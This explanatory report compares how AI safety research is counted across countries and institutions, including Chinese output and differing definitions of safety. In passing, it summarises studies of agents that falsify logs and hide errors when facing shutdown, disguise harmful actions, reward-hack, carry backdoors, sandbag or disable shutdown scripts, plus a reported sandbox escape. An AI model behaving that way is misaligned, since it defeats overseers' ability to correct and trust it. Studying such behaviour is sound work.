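The model sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of frontier models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which included everything else. Only the first class counts towards the safety total, so a paper on biased credit scoring could count as safety research for ETO but not here.

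The model identified 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability and alignment training were the largest subjects, followed by adversarial robustness (298 papers) and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, known as red-teaming (286). These four subjects made up 73% of the safety papers.

To see who was behind the research, the study's creators searched the first page and acknowledgments of each paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match and chose a lead organisation. By this measure, the leaders were:

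- MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, with 48 papers
- Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46
- Google DeepMind, with 42

The order changes if every paper with an author at the organisation counts. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

The rule for choosing a paper's lead institution favours fellowships and research institutes over companies. A fellowship can count as the lead even if it is named only in the acknowledgments, and Mila sometimes counts as the lead for papers that its members co-wrote or mentored. A company counts as the lead only if its own authors led the work, so a single DeepMind co-author among university researchers isn't enough.

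Suppose a doctoral student at the University of Toronto writes a paper during a MATS fellowship, with an Anthropic researcher as mentor and co-author. The paper would probably count toward MATS in the lead count, and it would count toward Anthropic in the affiliation count. ETO would credit Toronto and Anthropic, and therefore Canada and the United States, unless the student listed MATS on the paper.

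Most safety papers at these conferences have no visible link to the organisations on the list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The list's creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only about two percentage points.

The other 804 papers presumably have many authors at ordinary universities, which makes the study hard to compare with ETO's ranking. If Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon aren't on the list, they could have produced hundreds of the conference papers without appearing among the leaders.

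#### Could someone sort these papers by country?

The study doesn't include country totals, but they would be fairly easy to produce because it links to the papers. Someone could extract the affiliations from all 2,328 papers, match them to a registry of research organisations and calculate whole and fractional counts.

Assigning countries only to the organisations already on the list would be quicker but much less useful, because only about 600 papers, roughly a quarter of the total, have a confirmed link to one of those organisations. Some of those links are to funders. A link to MATS is also a poor guide to location, since its fellows may be enrolled at universities in other countries.

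### Two hundred papers chosen by hand

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, uses a far smaller selection of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The three institutions that contributed to the most papers were Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

The students wanted to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They started with landmark papers, then searched X, the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and the publications of prominent researchers for more. They compared the result with four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, recommendations from a research centre at Berkeley, a Harvard course syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

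| Selection | Papers | Years | Most prominent organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | about 56,000 | 2019–2024 | Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Three conferences, by affiliation (listed organisations only) | 2,328 | 2019–2026 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Hand-picked canon | 200 | 2015–2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind |

The companies that build the most advanced models become more prominent as the selection narrows, partly because they do influential work on the risks of those models. The selection method also favors them, because a search that starts with famous papers and researchers tends to find more work from the same institutions.

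The students measured collaboration as well as output. For each paper, they calculated the strength of the link between two institutions as ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. Ten authors split evenly give ln 26, or about 3.3, while a split of nine to one gives ln 10, or about 2.3. They then gave higher scores to institutions with strong links to other well-connected institutions.

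Elite universities ranked highest, and the three companies ranked much lower. The companies write many of the best-known papers, but they do more of that work among themselves. Still, 95.6% of the institutions belong to a single connected network, so the field isn't split into separate camps.

Readers who commented on the study thought 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and suspected that adding similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The same reader suggested another reason for the universities' central position, that fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that they needed to check this, and added that fellows may list the university where they are studying.

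Another reader objected that the set reflects what a particular community treats as canon. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinions, and that they had avoided keywords because these might distort the results in a fragmented field. They planned to compare their findings with a larger set.

The objection matters even more when comparing countries. Three of the four reading lists come from researchers at American institutions, and the fourth comes from an English-language forum popular with the same community. A respected Chinese group could be missing because none of these people read its work. The set is therefore good evidence of who is prominent in that community, but not a reliable measure of how much safety research each country produces.

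One commenter made a similar criticism of an earlier hand-built collection, the *TAI safety bibliographic database* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"). The commenter argued that judging papers by their authors' motives instead of their results could favour certain organisations.

### Does DeepMind count as British?

Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. DeepMind's papers probably count towards the United Kingdom in ETO's country table, although ETO doesn't say so directly.

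ETO takes an organisation's country from its record in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), if it has one. OpenAlex, which Stanford HAI uses for its general count of AI publications, also takes countries from ROR. The Curtin Open Knowledge Initiative's statistics page *Google DeepMind (United Kingdom)* lists the company under the United Kingdom. Even Google's own London office has a British record in ROR, *Google (United Kingdom)*, which lists Google (United States) as the parent.

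ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, by contrast, added the papers of most major subsidiaries to the parent company's total and listed the company under the country of its headquarters. It listed "Alphabet (including Google)" as a single American company, so DeepMind's papers were almost certainly counted as American. The tracker's company totals are separate from the Almanac's country counts, and ETO shut the tracker down in May 2026.

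A reorganisation at Google has made the assignment less reliable. In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California, into what Google DeepMind describes as a single team. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2024, the British company had no branches abroad, so colleagues in other countries presumably work for other parts of Google, though they may still put "Google DeepMind" on their papers.

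The table shows how ETO would probably assign four invented papers.

| Affiliation on the paper | Where the author works | Probable country in ETO's count |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, London | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| Google DeepMind, Mountain View | United States | United Kingdom, unless the matching system uses the address |
| Google, London | United Kingdom | United Kingdom or United States, depending on which Google record it matches |
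| Google Research, Mountain View | United States | United States |

These choices hardly affect the American total, but they could change the order of Germany and the United Kingdom. Germany has 117 more articles than the United Kingdom in ETO's count, and Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers in the conference study. The periods and definitions differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but one company can matter in a ranking this close. Papers with a co-author at a British university count towards the United Kingdom whichever choice is made.

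### The rest of British research

British output is spread across many institutions. The United Kingdom is third by number of top-cited articles, but no British organisation is in the top ten on that measure, so none has more than 73. Oxford was in the top ten in the previous release. But it ties for first place in the Scopus search for "AI safety" and "safe AI".

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research group that works directly on advanced models. ETO's rankings are a poor measure of its influence, partly because it is much newer than the universities and partly because it publishes some of its work as reports.

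The UK government also has a formal partnership with the country's best-known AI company. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers AI security and the use of AI in public services. The partnership gives British researchers another connection to frontier model development, but it isn't evidence of how many papers they publish.

### Reports, posts and system cards

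ETO's database includes journal articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints. It is less likely to include reports that companies publish only on their own websites. Examples include system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and research reports such as Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which is about the internals of language models.

ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* notes that companies such as Google and Microsoft may publish some of their cybersecurity research on websites that ETO doesn't track. The same seems likely for AI safety research.

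The conference study found only nine papers on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that can't be trusted, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Companies and independent research groups have also published work on both subjects outside conferences, which the study misses.

Adding this material to a count isn't simple. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is a database of safety papers whose creator was still looking for a better way to include forum and blog posts after releasing it. A post may be an early version of a later paper, so counting both would count the same research twice. A system card hundreds of pages long might also count the same as a four-page workshop paper.

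Leaving this work out probably lowers the American and British totals, although Chinese developers also publish technical reports. The effect on broad counts is probably small. Adding 500 missing American reports would raise ETO's total for the United States by only about 4%, but adding them to a narrow set of a few hundred papers would change the ranking completely.

### Who pays for it?

Philanthropists have funded safety organisations, many in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the conference study, 120 papers list Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, as a funder. The next two philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight.

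The pattern goes back several years. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made large grants to established organisations in 2020, while the Long-Term Future Fund gave more of its money to individuals. Large grants to existing groups would tend to keep research where it already was. This could plausibly explain some of the concentration, but the acknowledgments don't show how much money each country received or what its researchers would have done without it.

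Companies also fund research across borders, so a DeepMind paper can count as British research even though an American company paid for it. DeepMind received £1,325 million from other companies in its group for research and development in 2024, down from £1,527 million in 2023. These figures cover all its research, and the accounts don't list safety separately. Google LLC, its American parent, also promised to support it financially for at least another year.

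Public funding is harder to compare. The British government funds the AI Security Institute directly, while university researchers may use general science grants that aren't labelled as safety funding. The conference study's list focuses on safety organisations and their funders, so it probably misses much of the support from national science agencies.

These gaps make it hard to explain the American lead in the broad field. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers in the conference study, and its share of ETO's much larger set is probably smaller. Most of the American articles in that set probably depend on ordinary university budgets, public grants and company research departments.

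## What AI safety research is done in China?

Chinese researchers work on most of the same safety problems as researchers elsewhere. They study whether AI systems deceive people, attack models to find their weaknesses, and test whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Their safety papers on the most capable models alone rose from about six a month in mid-2023 to perhaps 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. These papers are still a small part of the Chinese output in broad counts such as ETO's.

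The monthly figures come from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that picks papers by hand. It published editions of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The latest edition, by Wagner, Lindblad, Ng and Tse, covers July 2025 to June 2026 and comes with a website for exploring Concordia's database of papers and research groups. Concordia announced this edition in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

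### Which papers Concordia counts

According to the May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected papers and preprints from April 2023 onwards that studied frontier models and had a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. By frontier models, it meant mainly large general-purpose models, along with AI models for scientific research. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were advanced enough to count, but GPT-3 wasn't.

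This rule excludes much of what ETO counts. It would exclude a paper on image classifiers that fail in fog, for example, however relevant it is to safety. Concordia accepted that it would lose many papers on smaller models because it wanted a clearly defined set. It also left out military weapons and the protection of model weights, data and buildings, which it treats as AI security. It included research on attacks against frontier models and on the misuse of those models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

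Alignment was the largest subject in the 2024 set. Robustness was also well represented, with work on jailbreaks and on hidden "backdoors" that make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Concordia found little research on interpreting frontier models, partly because much interpretability research uses smaller models, and Concordia's rule excluded those papers.

### From six papers a month to more than fifty

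In the May 2024 edition, Concordia reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month over the preceding seven months. Both averages come from the same dataset and follow the same rules, so comparing them is fairly safe.

The figure of 50 to 60 papers a month for mid-2026 is second-hand. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz describes what Concordia's website shows. He says output grew more than tenfold from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. The increase is eight- to tenfold from Concordia's own average of six a month, and three- to fourfold from the 15 a month of early 2024.

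Another figure makes it possible to check whether this is plausible. In a newsletter issue from spring 2026, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia put its database at over 700 papers for April 2023 to November 2025. The first 13 of those months account for about 130 papers:

7 × 6 + 6 × 15 = 132

That leaves about 570 papers for the next 19 months, or 30 a month.

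| Period | Papers a month | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Concordia's 2024 edition |
| Six months to about April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Concordia's 2024 edition |
| May 2024 to November 2025 | About 30 | Calculated from the total of over 700 |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | The Cognitive Revolution's account of Concordia's website |

The four figures are consistent and suggest that output has doubled roughly every 15 months since early 2024, with no sudden jump that would indicate a change in method.

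The later figures are comparable with the earlier ones only if Concordia has kept its 2024 rules. Even under the same rules, more papers would tend to qualify over time. In 2023, many researchers still ran their experiments on small language models. Large models have since become much easier to use, so a researcher who asks the same question in 2026 will probably test it on a model large enough to qualify. Some of the growth therefore comes from researchers switching to larger models, not from new interest in safety.

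Labenz also guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. The range is too wide to be much use, because China's output would match theirs at the low end and be several times smaller at the high end.

### The leading groups

Concordia identified the leading groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, who are usually the senior researchers. A group qualified if one of these researchers had at least three papers in the dataset. Eleven groups qualified in May 2024, compared with 13 on the October 2023 list.

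Concordia had set a much higher bar, which removed five groups, so the fall doesn't mean that interest had declined. It also merged two groups at Tsinghua University, because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both, and added four new ones. The rule favours groups with one prolific leader. A laboratory where ten people had each supervised two papers would not qualify, even with 20 papers in total.

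Most of the 11 groups were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory was on the list, as was Huang's group there. Other Tsinghua researchers worked with the company RealAI on whether doctored images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong worked on alignment, including ways to use a weaker model to correct a stronger one. A second Peking group found that it could use a language model's internal activity to identify what the model "believed" about a situation. Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University also had groups on the list.

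Some company research is hard to classify as Chinese. Concordia included ByteDance's Responsible AI team but left it off its map of locations because the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. It also included Microsoft Research Asia, whose parent company is American. A count by affiliation could credit some of these groups' papers to the United States.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, is probably the largest contributor. It accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. It has a dedicated safety programme, though safety isn't its main business, since it also builds the InternLM models. In 2025 it published a plan for managing severe risks, along with test results for frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which is otherwise fairly sceptical,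 describes those tests as building on the best practice elsewhere.

Companies contribute too, often with universities. ByteDance has published research on "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI team showed that attackers could plant backdoors in shopping agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the team concluded that developers can't simply patch the problem, because it results from training a model hard on an imperfect goal.

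#### Why so little comes from nonprofits

Small independent nonprofits produce a good deal of American and British safety research. China has very few, and ChinaTalk argues that the main reason is a lack of funding rather than a lack of concern. Chinese law directs charities towards state-approved causes, and most donations go to established ones such as health and education. A 2016 law also made foreign funding much harder to get. Some Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% of it at home. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety, with nothing comparable in China.

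A Chinese graduate who wants to work on AI safety usually has to join a university, a state-backed laboratory or a company. ChinaTalk argues that this makes it harder to pursue strange or unpopular questions for years, as some early Western researchers did.

University researchers in China need publications for their careers, while an American nonprofit may publish only a blog post. This difference probably causes paper counts to overstate China's share of the research.

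Tsinghua's College of AI launched an AI safety hub in July 2026. The Cognitive Revolution, whose host Nathan Labenz attended the launch, reports that speakers said they hoped to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI.

### Four papers from 2026

The four papers below come from different groups. The descriptions are based on the summaries in Concordia's spring 2026 newsletter. All four papers are about agents, which were attracting a lot of attention in China at the time.

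**Do agents break rules to finish a job?** Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten frontier models in dilemmas where they could complete the task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents facing possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. Others bent the rules to benefit the person or organisation they served. Better reasoning didn't reduce the overall rate of misbehaviour, but it shifted the behaviour from deception to open rule-breaking with a justification. The rates are high partly because the researchers designed the dilemmas to elicit misbehaviour, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in normal use.

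*AutoControl Arena*, by Yang Min's team at Fudan University, automates the building of realistic settings for testing whether AI agents will do something dangerous. These settings include files, emails and other people, and take a long time to build by hand. A language model can invent one quickly, but it may be inconsistent, for instance by showing a file that the agent has already deleted. The team therefore used ordinary Python code to run the files, databases and tools, and a language model to write the dialogue and other flexible parts. In the team's tests, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. The second result is more worrying because it suggests that better models would be harder to monitor.

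Shanghai AI Laboratory built AgentDoG, a set of small models that monitor an agent, flag unsafe behaviour, and identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. To test such monitors, the laboratory released a benchmark of 500 human-checked agent interactions involving about 1,575 different tools. It reports that, in its own comparison, AgentDoG diagnosed failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are general-purpose models not built for this task.

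Researchers at Tianjin University built AIR to handle an AI agent's failures after they happen, whereas most safety methods try to prevent them. AIR detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to block similar failures later. In tests on agents that write code, operate computers and act in physical environments, its success rates for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and removing the cause were each above 90%.

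Interpretability research, the weak area in 2024, also seems to be growing. In March 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, which starts from the idea that a model may give acceptable answers while its internal representations remain unaligned. The Cognitive Revolution also lists *SafeSeek*, a paper from the same month on finding the parts of a language model responsible for its safe behaviour.

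### What English-language databases miss

ETO's English-only count misses Chinese papers that never appear in English and some papers from Chinese journals it can no longer access. It probably also misses much of the work of government bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank under the industry ministry, tests companies' models, issues certificates and publicises the results. In November 2025 it published a long safety report, part of which ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translated into English. Neither the tests nor the report would normally count as an article.

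Some research hasn't been written up. In Shanghai, Labenz saw a presentation on isolating dangerous knowledge in particular parts of a model, so that developers could switch those parts off. The Cognitive Revolution searched for a paper on this work in English and Chinese and found none.

There seems to be no published estimate of how many Chinese safety papers the English-language databases miss. The best evidence, which is indirect, comes from Toner and Acharya's search with Chinese keywords. It found no additional clusters, which suggests that there was no large, separate Chinese literature on their subjects in 2022. The search provides little evidence about papers scattered across other fields or written since then.

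ETO's figures do at least show how large the gap would have to be to change the ranking. To close the American lead of 5,057 articles for 2019 to 2024, Chinese-language papers would have to make up about 43% of China's safety research:

5,057 ÷ (6,772 + 5,057) = 0.43

This is unlikely, because Chinese AI researchers have strong reasons to publish in English. For 2024 alone, however, the estimated gap between the two countries was only about 370 articles, and they would have been level if just 15% of China's safety papers that year were missing from the data. So leaving out Chinese-language papers lowers China's share in every period, but it probably changes which country ranks first only in the most recent years.

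#### Company research that stays private

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm counted only specific results for a named model, not general statements that a company had tested its model.

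The companies may have run many more tests in private. Colville, an analyst at ASPI, writes that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal tests. Z.ai, for example, published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

It's hard to say which country this biases the counts against. Chinese companies may be doing a lot of safety research that outsiders don't see, or they may be doing little. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which also keep some of their work private.

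### What is growing?

China's growth may reflect its researchers' increasing commitment to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Alternatively, most of the new papers may be ordinary work on robustness, or on content safety, which means stopping chatbots from producing offensive or banned text. The papers' subjects support either reading, depending on the count used.

The second reading fits ETO's broad count better. China's yearly output in that count grew by an estimated 1,670 articles between 2019 and 2024. Concordia's figures imply at most about 300 frontier safety papers in 2024, with 15 a month until April and up to 30 a month afterward. Even if ETO counted all of these, they would explain less than a fifth of the increase. Concordia surely missed some papers, but the conclusion would change only if it had missed most of them.

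Concordia's own set is a better test of the first reading, because its rules exclude ordinary robustness work on small models. Concordia already saw a change in 2024. Earlier evaluations had dealt mostly with toxicity, bias and banned content, while newer ones also tested for power-seeking and for help with chemical or biological weapons. The spring 2026 newsletter lists 12 technical papers, which fall roughly into these groups, going by their titles and summaries:

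| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Models or agents that misbehave or hide what they are doing | 4 |
| Keeping a model's safety training intact when someone trains it further | 3 |
| Monitoring agents and responding to failures | 2 |
| Attacks on models, and defences | 2 |
| Safety in scientific uses | 1 |

The first group is hard to classify as ordinary robustness or content safety research. Most of the others could count as either that or AI safety. Research on jailbreaks, for example, can help stop a model from giving instructions for a nerve agent, but it can also help stop it from swearing. Concordia chose papers it found interesting, so the list isn't a representative sample. Shanghai AI Laboratory is on four of the 12 papers, compared with its usual one in ten.

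Some Chinese papers test models against both the usual safety standards and Chinese values. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, for example, tests whether a model's answers are harmless and whether they respect values such as harmony. This is alignment research, but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from Western ones.

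Sceptics can also point to China's institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes mainly represented China abroad and didn't seem set up to test models itself. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. This is decent evidence about the government's priorities but weaker evidence about researchers, who can care about a risk before their government does.

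Chinese research on frontier safety seems to have grown quickly mainly because the whole field has. Concordia's monthly count of Chinese papers was about five times as high in 2024–25 as in mid-2023. At the three large conferences in the language-model study, safety papers from all countries increased about sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. The two sets of papers aren't strictly comparable, and the worldwide figure includes Chinese papers.

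## Do countries mean the same thing by AI safety?

Countries agree only in part on what AI safety means. Official documents from China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all cover AI-assisted cyberattacks and the use of AI to make weapons. They differ on bias, privacy and political content. China's framework covers all three, while the British government has told its AI institute not to focus on bias.

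These differences don't directly affect the counts, because ETO and Stanford HAI each apply one definition to papers from every country. But both definitions are American, and another definition could produce a different ranking.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents, and "security" suggests protection from enemies. Translators have to choose between the two when a Chinese title uses *anquan*.

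English translations of the Chinese word 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", vary. When CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, and other organisations released a set of industry commitments in July 2025, the English title used "Security and Safety", as reproduced in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). In 2026, a Chinese standards committee wrote guidelines on AI ethics. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) calls the draft "Ethical Security Guidelines", while SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) calls what appears to be the final version "Ethics-Safety Guidelines". The ChinAI newsletter uses both words, writing "safety/security".

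This affects any count that relies on English keywords. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks of language models, has "Security Governance" in its English title, where another translator might have written "safety governance". A search for "AI safety" could easily miss it. Translation may be one reason China ranks lower in the Scopus search than in ETO's count.

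### What does China's framework cover?

China's latest official list of AI risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee, and it works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework isn't binding, but regulators may use it as a guide, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

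TC260 divides the risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as the risk of a model inventing facts. Application risks come from how people use AI. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The framework addresses content control under inherent risks. TC260 says illegal output can result from attacks that bypass a model's guardrails or from unsuitable training data. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, the framework also covers illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security.

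Data security has its own long section, which includes poisoned training data, data of unknown origin, the improper collection of personal information, and private details that a model has memorised and might reveal.

On misuse, TC260 warns that AI lets people with little technical skill carry out complex cyberattacks. The 2025 version of the framework also dealt with terrorists obtaining knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that one of its proposed countermeasures was to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets.

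TC260's discussion of loss of control would be familiar to alignment researchers anywhere. It describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire permissions without authorisation. It also mentions reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test.

Other entries have little to do with what English speakers usually call AI safety. For example, TC260 counts foreign export controls as an inherent risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

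Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the 2025 version, but a list that long doesn't show which ones matter most to the government. They concluded that China's binding AI rules had been motivated mainly by control of politically sensitive content, and less by privacy, discrimination and jobs, and they didn't expect that to change. They also thought the new attention to weapons and loss of control was a real attempt to prepare for larger risks.

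#### CAICT's tests

CAICT's work covers a similar mixture. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) distinguishes AI *anquan* from older work on network and data security. It argues that AI risks take more varied forms, that defences are still experimental and that testing is harder.

In July 2025, CAICT published tests of 15 Chinese models, including models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, CAICT also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. About 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, and CAICT called this a new type of "content security risk". Researchers elsewhere often read the same kind of text for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone.

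CAICT is also interested in deception and control. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". A later report covers "value alignment lapses" along with criminal use of open-source models and the flood of low-quality AI content, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

#### Disagreement within China

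Chinese officials don't all emphasise the same risks. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks, with political security first, in an article summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He was concerned about hostile groups spreading political rumours with deepfakes. The other five risks were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, disruption to social governance and changes in warfare, and he didn't list loss of human control.

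Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, described the 2025 framework as a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control (China Daily, 2025).

Even a narrow technical problem can have several official meanings. TC260 treats data poisoning mainly as a threat to the accuracy and reliability of a model's output. The Ministry of State Security also warns that foreign enemies could use it for ideological infiltration, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*. A researcher who develops a defence against poisoning could describe the work either way, and would have good reason to choose the description that suits the funder.

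### Why did Britain and America drop "safety" from the names?

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They also said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech.

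The institute's research changed less than its new name suggests. Bias had never been its main subject, and its 2025 research agenda included alignment, control and the risks of autonomous systems. That year, Buhl and colleagues published a safety case based on debate, which is alignment research by almost any definition. The institute also tests whether models can escape from restricted environments. Researchers reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed one of the institute's sandboxes, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

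Not everyone in Britain accepted the narrower remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, criticised the decision to leave out bias.

The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It asked the centre to agree on voluntary tests with companies and to evaluate risks from cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also asked the centre to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems.

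The White House's AI Action Plan, published a month later, told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. A method that makes a chatbot refuse forbidden political questions could thus serve *anquan* in China, while an American evaluator could report the refusals as a problem. The plan also called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, so the government's new vocabulary didn't mean it had given up on those subjects.

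"Security" was still the preferred word in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order on "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which set up a voluntary system for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Three days later he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

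Many American researchers use "safety" to refer to more drastic risks. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Treating either his view or CAISI's remit as the American definition of AI safety would be misleading.

### Rights and systemic risk in the European Union

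The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In the Act, "safety" has much of the meaning it has in laws on machines or toys, and protection from discrimination comes under fundamental rights rather than safety. The Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so research on biased credit scoring is directly relevant to it.

The Act has a separate category, systemic risk, for the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk arises from a model's advanced capabilities, can spread widely through the products built on it, and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

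Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to help developers meet these duties. Its chapter on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risk assessment, protection of models and incident reporting. Developers who sign it must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list is much closer to the British institute's work than to the Act's rules on credit scoring.

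Europeans disagreed about which risks the code should require developers to assess. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected to a draft that made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. Someone counting European "AI safety" papers could reasonably base the definition on the whole Act or only on its category of systemic risk, but the narrower definition would exclude most research on fairness.

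### Six papers under four definitions

The table below shows how six invented papers would probably fare under four definitions. All six are in English and were accepted by one of Stanford HAI's six conferences. The narrow definition counts a paper only if its main subject is whether an advanced model's goals and behaviour match human intentions and values. The last column uses the risks in TC260's framework, which TC260 wrote to guide developers and regulators, not to count papers.

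| Paper | ETO | AI Index | Narrow alignment definition | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers that make a driving system misread a road sign | In (robustness) | In (security) | Out (not about an advanced model's goals) | In (robustness) |
| Reducing bias in credit scoring | In (unwanted bias) | In (fairness) | Out (not about an advanced model's goals) | In (bias and discrimination) |
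| Training on medical records without exposing patients | Usually out (privacy-preserving training) | In (privacy) | Out (about data, not goals) | In (leaks of personal information) |
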